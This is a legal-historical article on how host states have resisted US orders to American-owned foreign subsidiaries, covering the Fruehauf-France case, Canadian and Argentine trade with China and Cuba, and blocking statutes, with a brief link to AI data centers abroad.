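# When host states override US orders to American subsidiaries: Fruehauf, the Siberian pipeline, blocking statutes and AI computing abroad

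## How a US order reaches a subsidiary abroad and how a host state can oppose it

Suppose the US government forbids a company incorporated in France and owned by a Texas corporation to deliver certain machines, and the French government orders it to deliver them. The French company is a subsidiary, the Texas corporation is its parent, and France, where the subsidiary operates, is the host state. An extraterritorial order is one that a government addresses to people or companies outside its territory. Conflicts like this go back to the 1950s, when the United States began to apply its trade embargoes to foreign companies with American owners. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) found that American companies operate a large share of the data centers outside the United States, so the same conflict could now arise over the computers that train and run AI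 models.

A subsidiary is a separate legal company, formed under the host state's law, that signs its own contracts and answers to local courts. The parent owns shares, which let it choose the directors and so run the business. A branch is the parent itself doing business abroad, so an order to the parent binds it at once. When the European Economic Community protested against an American embargo in 1982, its memorandum based a company's nationality on where it was incorporated and where it had its registered office. *In the Wake of the Pipeline Embargo* (Cogswell, 1984) notes that the Community could cite the International Court of Justice, which had endorsed those criteria and found that no other test had won general acceptance.

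Corcoran observed in *The Trading with the Enemy Act* (1970) that US law does not generally treat a corporation organized abroad as an American national. Washington therefore needs some link other than nationality to command a French or Canadian subsidiary, and it has used two routes. The direct route treats the subsidiary as bound because Americans own or control it. The indirect route does not depend on the subsidiary's status. Washington instead threatens the parent or its officers, or threatens to cut off supplies that the subsidiary buys from the United States.

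### The American statutes

The oldest legal basis is the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, which lets the President regulate or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest. Congress wrote it for the war with Germany and extended it to peacetime emergencies in the 1930s. By the early 1970s it was the main source of Cold War sanctions, according to *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (Casey, Rennack and Elsea, 2024). In 1977 Congress limited it to wartime again but let the President continue existing programs by renewing them each year. Cuba is the only country still sanctioned under it, according to Belly of the Beast's *Trump Renews World War I Law to Sanction Cuba*. The latest renewal runs to September 14, 2027 (Federal Register, *Continuation of the Exercise of Certain Authorities*, 2026).

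The Export Administration Act of 1979 gave the President power to control exports of goods and technology for national security or foreign policy reasons. The Act was the basis of the 1982 embargo. Congress replaced most of it with the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is the legal basis for most modern sanctions. The President must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad, and may then freeze property and prohibit transactions. The act also allows the President to "direct and compel" transactions, so an order can require a dealing as well as forbid one. Presidents had declared 69 such emergencies by January 2024, and 39 were still in effect. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the act does not authorize tariffs, but the ruling left sanctions in place. According to the Congressional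 Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026), the majority contrasted tariffs with the act's other powers, which it linked to sanctions on foreigners and control of domestic companies in foreign trade.

### The "owned or controlled" test

All these statutes use the phrase "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". The 2018 act attaches it to goods, software and technology, and the older statutes attach it to persons as well. Congress did not define the phrase in the emergency statutes and let the President do so by regulation. The definition now in force for Cuba, in the eCFR's *Person subject to the jurisdiction of the United States* (the eCFR is the government's online edition of federal regulations), has four parts:

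1. any citizen or resident of the United States, wherever that person is;
2. any person within the United States;
3. any company or other organization formed under the law of the United States or of one of its states or territories;
4. any company or other organization, wherever formed or doing business, that American citizens, residents or companies own or control.

The last part makes a Canadian or French company answerable to the US government for what it does at home. The 1982 version also covered companies whose owners were merely present in the United States. Cogswell pointed out that a French owner of a French company could have brought it under the embargo by taking a vacation there.

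How much ownership is enough? The Cuban definition gives no figure. Corcoran found "substantial uncertainty" about the same words in the old rules on China: they plainly covered a wholly owned subsidiary, but the Treasury had reportedly taken the view that 40% could suffice where foreigners held the other shares in small lots. The rule for Iran, which the Treasury issued in 2012 to carry out an act of Congress, is more exact. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibitions on foreign entities owned or controlled by U.S. persons*, an American owns or controls a foreign entity in any of these cases:

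- the American holds at least 50% of the equity, by vote or by value;
- the American holds a majority of the seats on the board;
- the American otherwise controls the entity's actions, policies or personnel decisions.

The direct route is narrower today than this history might suggest. *OFAC Consolidated Note on 560.215 and 560.556*, a commentary for compliance staff, describes the Iran rules as the only program under the 1977 emergency act that applies most of its prohibitions to all American-owned foreign companies. Export controls have also moved away from ownership as a basis for jurisdiction. The definition of a "United States person" in the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* chapter covers American citizens, companies formed under American law and anyone in the United States, but not foreign subsidiaries.

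Export controls reach the subsidiary through its American equipment. They apply when the equipment leaves the United States, when it moves from one foreign country to another (a "reexport"), and when its use or user changes within the same foreign country (an "in-country transfer"). A rack of AI chips can come under the rules again years after delivery, without leaving the building, because a new customer starts to use it. The controls also bind American engineers on the subsidiary's staff as individuals.

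### Pressure on the parent, its officers and its supplies

Corcoran wrote that by 1970 the United States had apparently never tried to enforce its China embargo directly against a foreign subsidiary, and had acted against the American shareholders instead. The Iran rule similarly forbids the subsidiary to trade with Iran and exposes its American owner to a civil penalty if it trades anyway. The U.S. Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers* chapter caps that penalty at the greater of $250,000, before adjustment for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. This gives the parent a strong reason to use its votes to replace the subsidiary's directors.

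Corcoran warned that an American resident on the board of a Canadian subsidiary may be prosecuted for what the subsidiary does, even where the rules allow the company itself to make the trade. Under the 1977 act, a willful violation carries a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

The third way to put pressure on a subsidiary is to cut off its supplies. The Commerce Department can do this with a denial order, which cuts a named company off from American goods and technology. *Dresser Industries* (Appleton 1984) records that the first such order of the 1982 dispute barred a French subsidiary from any transaction involving "commodities or technical data exported from the U.S.", and that the department obtained it on the day it asked. A denial order takes effect without a foreign court's help because American suppliers have to stop selling to the company.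 The department soon issued similar orders against European companies that had no American parent and merely used American parts or designs.

Sanctions lawyers draw a related distinction between primary and secondary sanctions. Primary sanctions bind persons under US jurisdiction, including the subsidiaries that the Cuban and Iranian rules cover. With secondary sanctions, the United States threatens to penalize foreigners outside that jurisdiction for dealing with a target. It may cut off their access to American banks or put them on the Treasury's SDN list, which freezes their assets and bars Americans from dealing with them. For example, an order of May 1, 2026 on Cuba exposes foreign banks to secondary sanctions if they conduct or facilitate significant transactions for anyone Washington designates under it, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). A host state's own bank can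 thus have good reason to refuse a payment that the state wants it to make.

### Grounds of jurisdiction

International lawyers distinguish the power to make law for some person or conduct (jurisdiction to prescribe) from the power to compel obedience (jurisdiction to enforce). A state may in some cases legislate for conduct abroad, but it may not send its officials to enforce that law in another state without that state's consent. The United States can therefore write a rule for a factory in France and fine the owner in Texas, but only French officials can lawfully enter the factory and make it ship goods or stop shipping them.

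For the power to make law, the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, an influential summary by American jurists, gives four grounds that matter here:

- Territory: a state may regulate conduct, persons and things within its borders.
- Nationality: it may regulate its own nationals at home and abroad.
- Protection of security: it may regulate certain conduct by foreigners abroad that is directed against its security or a few similar interests.
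- Effects: it may regulate conduct abroad that has, or is intended to have, a substantial effect within its territory.

States accept territory and nationality as grounds for jurisdiction in principle but disagree about how they apply. The host state clearly has territory on its side, and it has nationality too if the place of incorporation decides a company's nationality. The US claim works only if ownership can also make a company American. The European memorandum of 1982 rejected that reading and denied that goods or technology keep a nationality once they are abroad. It also rejected national security and the effects doctrine as grounds, because the Reagan administration had not invoked national security and the Europeans thought it inconceivable that the sales had the direct, foreseeable and substantial effects in America that the effects doctrine requires.

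The *Restatement (Fourth)* of 2018, which succeeded that summary, bases these grounds on the broader idea that a state needs a "genuine connection" with whatever it regulates. Ryngaert (2021), in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, regrets that the Restatement's drafters left the phrase largely undefined. Much of the force of secondary sanctions depends on dollar payments between foreigners that clear through American banks. Ryngaert asks whether clearing alone gives such a payment a genuine connection with the United States, and he has argued elsewhere that it does not.

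A subsidiary or parent that raises these objections in an American court starts at a disadvantage. Judges presume that Congress legislates only for American territory and try to read statutes consistently with international law, but a clear statute overrides both presumptions. The 1987 summary treated the ban on unreasonable exercises of jurisdiction as a rule of international law. Ryngaert notes that the 2018 version reduces reasonableness to a guide for reading American statutes. On that view, interference with another state's authority may be reasonable if it advances a legitimate American interest. He accepts that state practice never made the older rule customary international law, but he would keep a role for reasonableness through general principles of international law.

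Legal authority alone does not determine which government a subsidiary obeys. Richardson and colleagues point out that several governments may claim jurisdiction over the same data center, and that whether any claim leads to control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements.

### The host state's instruments

A host state can oppose a US order by replacing the people who make the subsidiary's decisions, or by making it illegal or expensive for the subsidiary to obey the order. Host states have repeatedly used five methods to do this.

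A court in the host state can appoint a provisional administrator, as a French court did for Fruehauf-France in 1965. The government does not have to act, because someone with a stake in the company, such as a minority shareholder or a director, can ask the court to protect the company from harm. The court then temporarily replaces the directors with the administrator, and the managers must follow the administrator's instructions. The parent keeps its shares but cannot use the board to stop a delivery.

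In a requisition, the government itself orders the company to supply goods or services, either to the state or at its direction. France used one in 1982. The directors stay in office and must carry out the order whatever the parent tells them. Appleton reports that employees of the French company personally faced civil and criminal penalties if they disobeyed.

A ban on compliance usually rests on a blocking statute, a law that forbids companies to obey named foreign measures and denies those measures effect at home. The legislature passes the ban, and officials or courts apply it. Article 5 of the EU's blocking regulation is the best-known example. Managers may not follow the American rule unless the statute allows exemptions and the authorities grant one. The ban's weakness is that a company that wants to leave a market can say it did so for commercial reasons. The United States also has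 a law of this type. Its anti-boycott rules forbid companies to support certain foreign boycotts of friendly countries, and for this purpose the 2018 act does cover foreign subsidiaries that an American company controls in fact. It also covers foreign companies' permanent establishments in the United States, so Washington claims authority as both host state and parent state.

A customer whose order is not filled can sue on its own, asking a court in the host state to enforce the contract. The court decides whether the American ban excuses the subsidiary. If it does not, the subsidiary must deliver or pay. The American statutes provide that no one is liable "in any court" for acting in good faith on an order under them, but a Dutch or French judge applies that clause only if Dutch or French law provides for it. The risk of such lawsuits was high in 1982 because the embargo covered contracts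 that companies had already signed and begun to perform.

Seizure is the most drastic step a host state can take. It takes the assets, the shares or the right to run the company, under a statute or an emergency power, and the managers then answer to whomever it puts in charge. The parent loses control and perhaps its property, with or without compensation. American law also allows seizure, but the 1977 act permits outright confiscation only during armed hostilities or after an attack.

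All five give the host state power over people and property within its borders, but none requires an American supplier to keep sending spare parts.

### Foreign sovereign compulsion

A company that obeys the host state may still have to defend itself in the United States. It can plead foreign sovereign compulsion, the defence that a company should not be punished for doing what the state where it acted required. That state must have commanded the act; permission or encouragement is not enough. Two states can also regulate the same conduct without creating the conflict that the defence requires. In 1993 the US Supreme Court applied American antitrust law to London reinsurers already regulated under British law, and found no conflict between the two countries' laws.

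A company's own conduct also affects whether it can plead compulsion. When Dresser Industries, the parent in the 1982 dispute, raised this defence on behalf of its French subsidiary, the US government replied, according to Appleton, that the subsidiary had not shown that it tried to get relief from the French order and had acted in bad faith by encouraging France to issue it. On this view, the defence is available to a company that resisted its host government. But a company that wants to keep its contracts has good reason to ask the host government for such an order, and it may lose the defence if there is a record of its request. Appleton thought the fairness of punishing such a request mattered less than how far, if at all, the law of the parent's country should bind a foreign subsidiary. The courts never answered that question, because Washington lifted the embargo in November 1982.

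## Fruehauf-France, 1965: a French court appoints an administrator

In 1965 a French court took control of Fruehauf-France, a trailer manufacturer, away from the directors its American owners had chosen. The court appointed an administrator to run the company and complete a contract for goods bound for China, which the US embargo prohibited. Lawyers know the case as *Fruehauf v. Massardy*, after the American parent and the French manager who opposed it.

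### Berliet's order and the instruction to cancel

The parent, Fruehauf of Detroit, built truck trailers. Raoul Massardy signed a licence with its president in 1945 to import them into France, and Fruehauf-France was formed a year later, according to Calviac (2017), in *Fruehauf : historique*. The company at first assembled parts shipped from the United States, but by 1958 it had opened a factory at Auxerre. In 1965 Massardy was its president and general manager. The American parent owned two thirds of the company and French investors the rest, according to Corcoran (1968), in *The Trading with the Enemy Act and the Controlled Canadian Corporation*.

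The customer was Automobiles Berliet, a truck manufacturer in Lyon. Until the early 1960s it had exported trucks to China from its Moroccan and Algerian subsidiaries (Robin, 2011, *Berliet, un constructeur automobile français face au marché chinois (années 1950-1960)*). France and the People's Republic established diplomatic relations in 1964, and in 1965 Berliet signed an agreement to license its truck designs to China, the first French transfer of technology to that country. The agreement was worth 41 million francs, according to the enthusiasts' website China Car History (*The amazing story of Paul Berliet and China*, 2018). Berliet therefore had good reason not to disappoint its Chinese customers that year.

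Berliet ordered trailers from Fruehauf-France to resell to China. Corcoran counts 60 trailers. Quimbee's *Fruehauf Corp. v. Massardy*, a case summary for law students, describes a large volume of trailers, semi-trailers and other truck equipment.

Western governments limited their trade with communist countries through COCOM, a committee that kept a common list of strategic goods and included Japan and all the NATO members except Iceland. The United States went further and, since December 17, 1950, had prohibited practically all trade with China, including trade by American-owned companies abroad. Corcoran noted that no other major Western industrial nation had a total embargo. A French-owned trailer manufacturer could thus have accepted an order that the American rules barred Fruehauf-France from accepting.

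The US Treasury administered the embargo. American authorities began to investigate the sale as a possible violation, and the Treasury had apparently notified the parent. As usual, the Treasury put pressure on the American parent rather than the subsidiary. Corcoran notes that even a request for an exemption had to come from the parent. The law allowed fines of up to $10,000 and prison terms of up to ten years. The Treasury could also rely on the parent's fear of bad publicity and trouble winning government contracts.

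Fruehauf-International, which supervised the group's foreign companies, then directed Fruehauf-France to terminate the contract. Fruehauf-France asked Berliet to cancel it voluntarily. According to Quimbee, Berliet declined and threatened to sue.

That refusal left the subsidiary with a problem its own board could not solve. Its American owners and directors risked prosecution at home if it delivered, but it would owe damages to its most important export customer if it did not. Massardy resigned, as did others in key posts. He and the French directors and officers, who were in the minority, sued the American side of the company in the French commercial court, whose judges are business people rather than career magistrates.

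The court appointed a provisional administrator and had the company complete the contract. Fruehauf of Detroit appealed. On May 22, 1965 the Paris Court of Appeal upheld the appointment, and the sale went ahead.

### The company's interest against the majority's votes

Shareholders with most of the votes normally decide how a company is run, and a French judge does not overrule them for making a poor business decision. But French law treats the interest of the company (*intérêt social*) as distinct from the interests of its shareholders, and a majority may not use its votes against the company's interest. The Paris court applied this principle to the choice of who should manage Fruehauf-France. It said that a judge asked to appoint an administrator should put the company's interests ahead of the personal interests of some shareholders, even if those shareholders are the majority.

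It was then a question of fact whether the cancellation would harm the company, and the French directors had figures to show that it would. Berliet accounted for 40 percent of Fruehauf-France's exports, and breaking the contract would expose the company to damages of more than five million francs. The commercial court concluded from these two findings that it was doubtful the company could stay in business. If it collapsed, more than 600 French employees would lose their jobs.

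The 40 percent is a share of exports, so without knowing Fruehauf-France's domestic sales we cannot tell how much it depended on Berliet overall. The damages are more persuasive. If the order was for 60 trailers, five million francs comes to over 80,000 francs per trailer, which the company would have had to pay on top of losing the income from the sale. The loss of 600 jobs depended on the whole company failing, which the court considered a real danger but could not be certain of.

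Employment also fits the doctrine less neatly than the damages do. A claim for five million francs plainly harms a company, whereas job losses harm the employees and the region. Corcoran read the court as relying on public policy, including the level of employment. On a narrower reading, the jobs mattered because the company's interest includes the survival of the business and so of its workforce. The difference is important for other countries because a judge who took a company's interest to mean only that of its shareholders would need another basis for the same result, which public policy could provide.

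The court could decide this without ruling on whether the United States had any right to regulate a French company. It treated the American embargo as the majority's reason for wanting to cancel, and asked what cancellation would do to Fruehauf-France. A considerable advantage of using company law is that a host state's judges can act without declaring a foreign law invalid or needing a statute against it.

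French courts still appoint provisional administrators, though reluctantly. Revue Banque quotes a ruling of December 4, 2002 that calls the appointment an exceptional measure. Under that ruling, economic and financial difficulties do not justify it, even if they are serious, unless they result from one of two causes:

- irregularities that put the company in danger;
- acts or failures of the directors that are likely to harm the company's interest.

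Fruehauf-France seems to meet the second condition. Its difficulties came from an instruction to break a contract, which the American directors meant to follow, rather than from a weak market or bad accounts.

A court can also take the milder step of naming a *mandataire ad hoc*, a representative with a specific task, such as calling a shareholders' meeting, while the directors remain in office. CREDA's *Distinguer les conditions de nomination du mandataire ad hoc* (2022), a commentary from the business-law research centre of the Paris chamber of commerce, points out that France's highest civil court treats the two measures inconsistently. The court faults lower judges for adding conditions to the statute when they appoint such a representative, yet it adds its own conditions for appointing a provisional administrator, although both requests rest on the same article of the code of civil procedure.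 The stricter treatment is understandable, since an administrator displaces the people whom the owners elected, but judges made these conditions and can tighten or relax them.

### What part the French government played

In 1965 private individuals sued over the trade with China, and a French court decided the case under company law. Neither Quimbee nor Corcoran names a ministry among the parties or mentions a government order to deliver. The idea of France forcing an American company to trade fits 1982 better, when the French government requisitioned Dresser France's goods for the Soviet pipeline.

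The French government wanted trade with China. Robin's *France Facing the People's Republic of China (1949-1964)* describes a policy of building up economic relations with China while drawing as little attention to them as possible. By his account, economic and technical relations were already intensifying when President de Gaulle decided to recognize the People's Republic in January 1964. China Car History adds that de Gaulle urged French businessmen to trade with China and persuaded Paul Berliet, the head of the truck company, to attend a French industrial exhibition in Beijing in 1965. The site is a weak source for de Gaulle's private persuasion, but the story is consistent with the policy Robin describes.

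None of this shows that the government arranged the lawsuit or influenced the judges. These accounts do not mention such involvement, but that does not rule it out, since a discreet government might have left few traces. Still, the people involved had reason enough to act without encouragement from a minister. Berliet wanted its trailers, the French shareholders stood to lose a third of whatever the company lost, and the French managers stood to lose the company they had built. At most, the evidence shows that the judges were deciding a case in which the outcome that suited the company also suited French foreign policy.

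Because the suit was private, the French government did not have to issue an order against an ally's embargo, and the US government did not have to respond to a formal act of the French state. Both governments could treat the outcome as a matter for the courts.

### Why Washington let the matter drop

The United States did not punish the parent company, Fruehauf of Detroit. Three years later, Corcoran found no evidence that anyone had tried to prosecute the company, its officers or its shareholders, although he thought the French company had clearly engaged in a prohibited transaction.

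Fruehauf-France technically remained subject to the American rules after the administrator was appointed, because its Detroit parent still owned two thirds of the shares. But the parent could no longer make the subsidiary obey. The Treasury had been threatening the parent to make it stop the sale, and the threat had no further purpose once the parent could not do so.

A prosecution would also have been hard to win, because the statute punished only willful violations. A prosecutor would have had to show that Fruehauf of Detroit willfully took part in a sale it had tried to prevent. The company had passed the Treasury's demand to its subsidiary and then appealed the French court's decision.

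The Treasury's position also had a more general weakness. Corcoran argued that the regulations, properly read, made the foreign subsidiary liable for its own sales and did not make American shareholders liable merely because they held shares. He knew of no court decision on the point. The Treasury had obtained compliance through warnings and had never needed to test its interpretation in court, and the Fruehauf affair would have been a poor test case. The Treasury could instead have pursued Fruehauf-France itself, but American courts often had no power over a foreign subsidiary that did no business in the United States, and trying to punish the company for obeying an administrator would have meant a direct conflict with a French court.

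American citizens on the subsidiary's board faced more legal risk than the parent's shareholders, though as far as Corcoran could determine, the Treasury had not prosecuted any individual director under these rules. It did, however, use the threat of prosecution. Craig's 1970 *Harvard Law Review* article on the Fruehauf case reported the department's position on the similar rules for Cuba, which was that proof that an American sat on the board of a foreign company trading with Cuba was enough to threaten that director with prosecution. Corcoran doubted that this was good law, because a violation had to be willful, but thought the threat alone could prevent sales. Once the French court appointed an administrator for Fruehauf-France, the American directors no longer ran the company and could hardly be held responsible for what it delivered.

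The outcome was therefore rather convenient for the parent. If the cancellation had stood, the parent would have borne two thirds of the subsidiary's loss through its shareholding, or more than 3.3 million francs if the estimate of damages was right. If it had allowed the sale voluntarily, it would have risked prosecution. Because a court made the decision instead, the subsidiary kept its customer and the parent had an explanation to give the Treasury. There is no sign that the parent sought this result, and its appeal suggests the opposite. The appeal also helped the parent, because the US government could hardly accuse a company that had fought the French decision through two courts of having invited it. The government later made a similar accusation against Dresser France.

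The US government was lenient in this case but kept its claim over foreign subsidiaries. When the Treasury relaxed the China rules in December 1969, it licensed many of the subsidiaries' sales but kept the definition that made them subject to American jurisdiction.

### Whether the court wronged the American majority

The American directors argued that the commercial court had no jurisdiction to interfere in the company's management on behalf of minority shareholders. They had good arguments on their side. Fruehauf of Detroit had paid for two thirds of the company, and the point of holding a majority is to decide when shareholders disagree. The French investors knew they were joining an American group, whose owners had to obey American law. The Americans also weren't trying to enrich themselves. In the usual dispute of this kind, the majority takes something from the company, for instance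 by selling it goods at an inflated price. Here the majority would have lost twice as much as the minority from the broken contract.

Cancellation would have protected the majority shareholder, the American parent, and the American directors from prosecution in the United States. The French minority shareholders faced no such danger, but they would have shared the cost through Fruehauf-France. Seen this way, the Americans were using the subsidiary's money to solve their own problem, though their government had imposed it on them. If they had offered to cover the damages owed to Berliet, the case for an administrator would have been considerably weaker, because those damages were the main threat to the company's survival.

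The strength of the American complaint also depends on whether Washington was entitled to regulate the sale. Craig's article examined whether American or international law allows the United States to claim jurisdiction over a foreign company because Americans own or control it, an analysis Corcoran called thorough. Corcoran thought the claim dubious, both in international law and as policy, where a company had no substantial contact with the United States apart from its shareholders. If he was right, the US government had pressed the American majority to make a French company follow a rule that did not properly apply to it, and the majority had a fair grievance against the Treasury more than against the French court. If ownership is a sufficient basis for jurisdiction, the grievance against the court is stronger, because the judges had prevented the owners from carrying out a legal duty.

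In either case the harm to the parent was limited. It kept its shares, and the court did not make it pay anything to the minority. The business also recovered from the quarrel. Calviac records that Fruehauf-France started to build shipping containers at Auxerre in 1968 and bought a competitor's trailer business in 1972. He still mentions an American parent in 1988, when the French company was buying from it the remaining stakes in its British, Dutch and German affiliates. The main harm to the parent was learning that a majority holding in a French company did not guarantee control when the US government most wanted it to exercise that control.

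### What the remedy required

Corcoran thought Canada might copy the technique used in the case. Canadian minority shareholders in an American-controlled company could ask a court to stop the parent from cancelling an order, and he thought a Canadian judge might well agree for reasons similar to the French court's. The government could require such companies to have a significant minority of Canadian shareholders, who would act as watchdogs. It could also pass a law requiring that most of the directors be neither American citizens nor American residents, which would make it harder for Washington to enforce the embargo by threatening the board.

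He also saw why the technique might seldom work. Ordinary shareholders do not usually know which export orders a company has received, and may not care enough to find out. Massardy was exceptionally well placed because he ran the company and knew about the contract, the customer's threat and the parent's instruction. A subsidiary wholly owned by its American parent has no local shareholders. Some of its directors or managers might still go to court, but they would owe their positions to the parent and have no investment of their own to protect.

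The remedy also depended on timing. Fruehauf-France had already accepted Berliet's order when the Treasury intervened, and the damages it would owe for breaking that contract persuaded the court. A company that turns down an order owes the customer nothing, and its minority shareholders can complain only of a lost opportunity. Corcoran observed that an American parent could organize its group so that foreign orders never reached the subsidiary for acceptance, which would leave no contract for a court to protect.

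## Canada, Argentina and Mexico: American subsidiaries and trade with China and Cuba

Many American companies with Canadian subsidiaries had already arranged their exports in this way. In 1959 Harold Winch, a member of the Canadian Parliament, read out letters that American-owned manufacturers had sent to a trading company that had offered to represent them in China. Chain-Belt (Canada) had replied in 1956 that its parent's export department in Milwaukee handled all its foreign sales, and Canadian Allis-Chalmers gave much the same answer. In the letters that Corcoran reproduces, only Canadian Sandpapers openly blamed American policy. A corporate group may have good commercial reasons to handle exports from one office, but the arrangement also meant that a Canadian factory seldom had to refuse a Chinese order in public.

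### Chinese orders in Canada

In the best-known refusal, the Ford Motor Company would not let its Canadian subsidiary consider selling 1,000 vehicles to China, because the US Treasury had ruled that its regulations covered the sale. Canada allowed such trade, subject to the COCOM list of strategic goods, and had sent a trade mission to China in late 1957. News of the refusal came out early in 1958 and caused an outcry in Parliament.

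Even here the facts are uncertain. Gordon Churchill, the minister of trade and commerce, told Parliament in June 1958 that he had no direct proof that China had placed the order or that another government had caused its cancellation. Corcoran allowed that some of the Chinese approaches may have been mere inquiries, meant to stir up trouble between Canada and the United States. He collected several other cases, mainly from parliamentary debates:

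| Company | Goods for China | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Aluminium Company of Canada (Alcan), 1958 | Aluminium worth $1 million | The company refused the order |
| Rayonier, 1958 | Wood pulp | Washington granted a license, but the sale fell through |
| B. F. Goodrich, by January 1959 | Rubber belting | The parent reportedly stopped the sale |
| Fairbanks-Morse, by 1960 | Reconditioned railway engines | Washington granted a license, but the sale fell through |
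| Makers of car parts, 1963–65 | Car parts | The companies refused to supply Canadian exporters |

Alcan had no American parent to give it instructions. In 1966, more than 25,000 American shareholders held about 60 percent of its shares. Alcan feared losing sales in the United States, so it turned down the order during a recession, when Canadian aluminium workers were losing their jobs. Corcoran doubted that the US government would have prosecuted it.

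The Canadian government raised the matter with President Eisenhower when he visited Ottawa in July 1958. Prime Minister Diefenbaker reported that Washington would look favorably on exempting the American parent whenever refusing an order might affect Canadian economic activity. The subsidiary would tell its parent about the order, and the parent could apply for a license. The subsidiary would also tell the Canadian government, which would take up the order with Washington if it was genuine, posed no security threat and mattered to the economy.

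This apparent concession helped only a subsidiary that wanted to make the sale and had a parent willing to apply. Washington granted licenses for the wood pulp and the railway engines, but neither sale went through, and Corcoran saw no sign of a substantial increase in licensed trade. When Canadian exporters complained that they could not get car parts, their government declined to intervene between private companies. In nearly all these cases, the subsidiary gave way and Canada tolerated it. Nobody can say how much trade Canada lost, because only the cases that companies failed to keep quiet became public.

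Legal permission did not always change companies' behavior either. The 1963 US regulations on Cuba exempted foreign subsidiaries that sold goods made outside the United States, largely because of Canadian complaints about the China rules. But in 1965, American-controlled flour mills in Canada refused to grind wheat that the Soviet Union had bought for Cuba, and in 1968 a Belgian subsidiary of Sperry Rand cancelled a $1.2 million order for farm machinery. The exemption covered the company but not its American directors, whom the Treasury threatened to prosecute.

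### The China license of December 1969

On December 24, 1969, the Treasury gave foreign subsidiaries a general license to trade with China. A general license is a published permission that anyone who meets its terms can use without applying. Corcoran explained in his second article that the Treasury kept its claim to jurisdiction and added a section authorizing some of what the old rules prohibited. The subsidiaries could now trade, but the US government could withdraw the license.

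The license excluded strategic goods, payments in US dollars and "merchandise of U.S. origin". The Treasury did not say how much American content made a product American. Corcoran pointed out that a Canadian paper mill might lose its right to sell newsprint to China because it used American chemicals. Under the 1965 US-Canadian agreement on trade in cars, probably every car that an American-owned plant built in Canada contained some American parts. The new license might therefore not have covered the 1,000 vehicles that had started the quarrel.

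In May 1971 the Treasury allowed payments in dollars, and in June Washington allowed exports of listed non-strategic American goods to China. Washington gave way on the trade mainly because President Nixon was by then seeking better relations with China, and Corcoran called Canada an incidental beneficiary.

### Argentine cars and Canadian locomotives, 1974

Argentina put much more direct pressure on the American companies. In 1973 it restored diplomatic relations with Cuba and lent it $200 million to buy Argentine industrial goods. Henry Kissinger, then both secretary of state and national security adviser, described the result to Nixon in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* (1974). A Cuban purchasing mission had asked at least six American firms in Argentina for prices, and Cuba had then placed a firm order with Chrysler for 3,000 cars a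 year for three years. The Argentine government insisted that the subsidiaries sell, while American rules prohibited the sales.

A US official asked the Argentine foreign minister, Alberto Vignes, whether another procedure could avoid a dispute between the two countries. According to Krebs, in *Telegram 1100 From the Embassy in Argentina to the Embassy in Brazil* (1974), Vignes answered that the American subsidiaries operated under Argentine law and that Argentina could not let foreign governments or company headquarters dictate its policy.

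Nixon authorized the sales, and in April 1974 the State Department announced that it had lifted the ban for Ford, General Motors and Chrysler in Argentina. *Concessions by U.S* (1974), a news agency report in New Zealand's newspaper archive, Papers Past, noted that Argentina had asked for this for months. American officials described it as a gesture to help the companies. Kissinger had reported in February that Argentina was moving towards the American position "on every issue but Cuba", according to a note to the State Department's *Transcript of a Telephone Conversation Between President Nixon and Secretary of State* (1974). A dispute over the car sales would have put that cooperation at risk.

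In this dispute the US government gave way, and Argentina got its exports without a court case or a seizure. Cuba's order was large enough to make the consequences of refusal clear. The Argentine government had also financed the order and, unlike Canada's government in 1958, told the companies what it expected of them.

Canada was less successful that spring, when Nixon refused to license a sale of locomotives to Cuba by MLW-Worthington, an American-controlled builder in Montreal. Kissinger and Shultz (1974) had advised him to grant the license because the Canadian government attached great importance to the sale and was being helpful over energy, a few months after the Arab oil embargo began. They also warned him that members of the Organization of American States would see a license as inconsistent with American assurances that policy on Cuba was not changing. Bill Timmons, Nixon's adviser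 on relations with Congress, opposed the license.

Washington may have given a friendlier government less than it gave Argentina because a second exception so soon after the first would have looked like a new policy. Washington did not give way at that point, but its refusal does not show whether the locomotives reached Cuba. The company soon stopped being a test of American ownership because Bombardier, a Canadian manufacturer, bought the majority interest in 1975, according to CNRHA's *American Locomotive Co. / Montreal Locomotive Works*.

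### The relaxation of 1975 and its reversal

Officials in Washington expected more such requests. Early in 1975 Low, who worked on Latin America at the National Security Council, forwarded a recommendation from several agencies to let subsidiaries trade with Cuba wherever the host government's policy permitted it. Kissinger wanted to wait until after a meeting of the Organization of American States, and the US government announced the change on August 21, 1975.

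A timeline from the A-Mark Foundation sets out the terms. The host country had to require the trade by law or favor it as a matter of policy. The subsidiary had to make non-strategic goods in that country and could not pass on American technology beyond what a buyer needed for operation and maintenance. It could not use dollar accounts, or dollar financing other than ordinary short-term credit. Its American directors still could not take part in the trade.

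The change considerably relaxed the rules in practice, although it was stricter on paper in one respect, because the Treasury repealed the general license of 1963 and each subsidiary now had to apply for its own license. *Dealing with U.S. Extraterritorial Sanctions and Foreign Countermeasures* (Clark 1999) cites a Treasury official's account that the department issued these licenses automatically to companies that met the conditions.

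The arrangement lasted under presidents who were hostile to Cuba. The Multinational Monitor's *Ford Sells Cuba Trucks* (1981) reports that the Reagan administration let Ford's Argentine subsidiary sell Cuba 300 trucks and spare parts for $6.3 million in 1981. It adds that since 1975 the Commerce Department had normally approved products with up to 20 percent American parts, which dealt with the problem Corcoran had found in the China license. Clark reports that trade between Cuba and the foreign subsidiaries of American companies had reached an estimated $718 million by 1991.

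Congress ended the 1975 licensing policy with the Cuban Democracy Act of 1992, which forbids the Treasury to issue licenses under that policy except for contracts signed before October 23, 1992. Because Washington had relaxed the rules only by granting licenses, Congress could restore the full ban without claiming any new jurisdiction. The act also meant that a president could no longer license a sale to satisfy an ally, as Nixon had done to settle the Argentine dispute.

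### Canada's blocking statute

By then Canada had a law to counter such orders. In 1968 Corcoran had found it hard to imagine a useful statute, since Parliament could hardly require companies to trade with China. The Government of Canada's *Foreign Extraterritorial Measures Act* (1985), which Parliament first passed in 1984, allows the government to forbid a company from refusing a sale in order to comply with a foreign measure, without obliging the company to make any sale.
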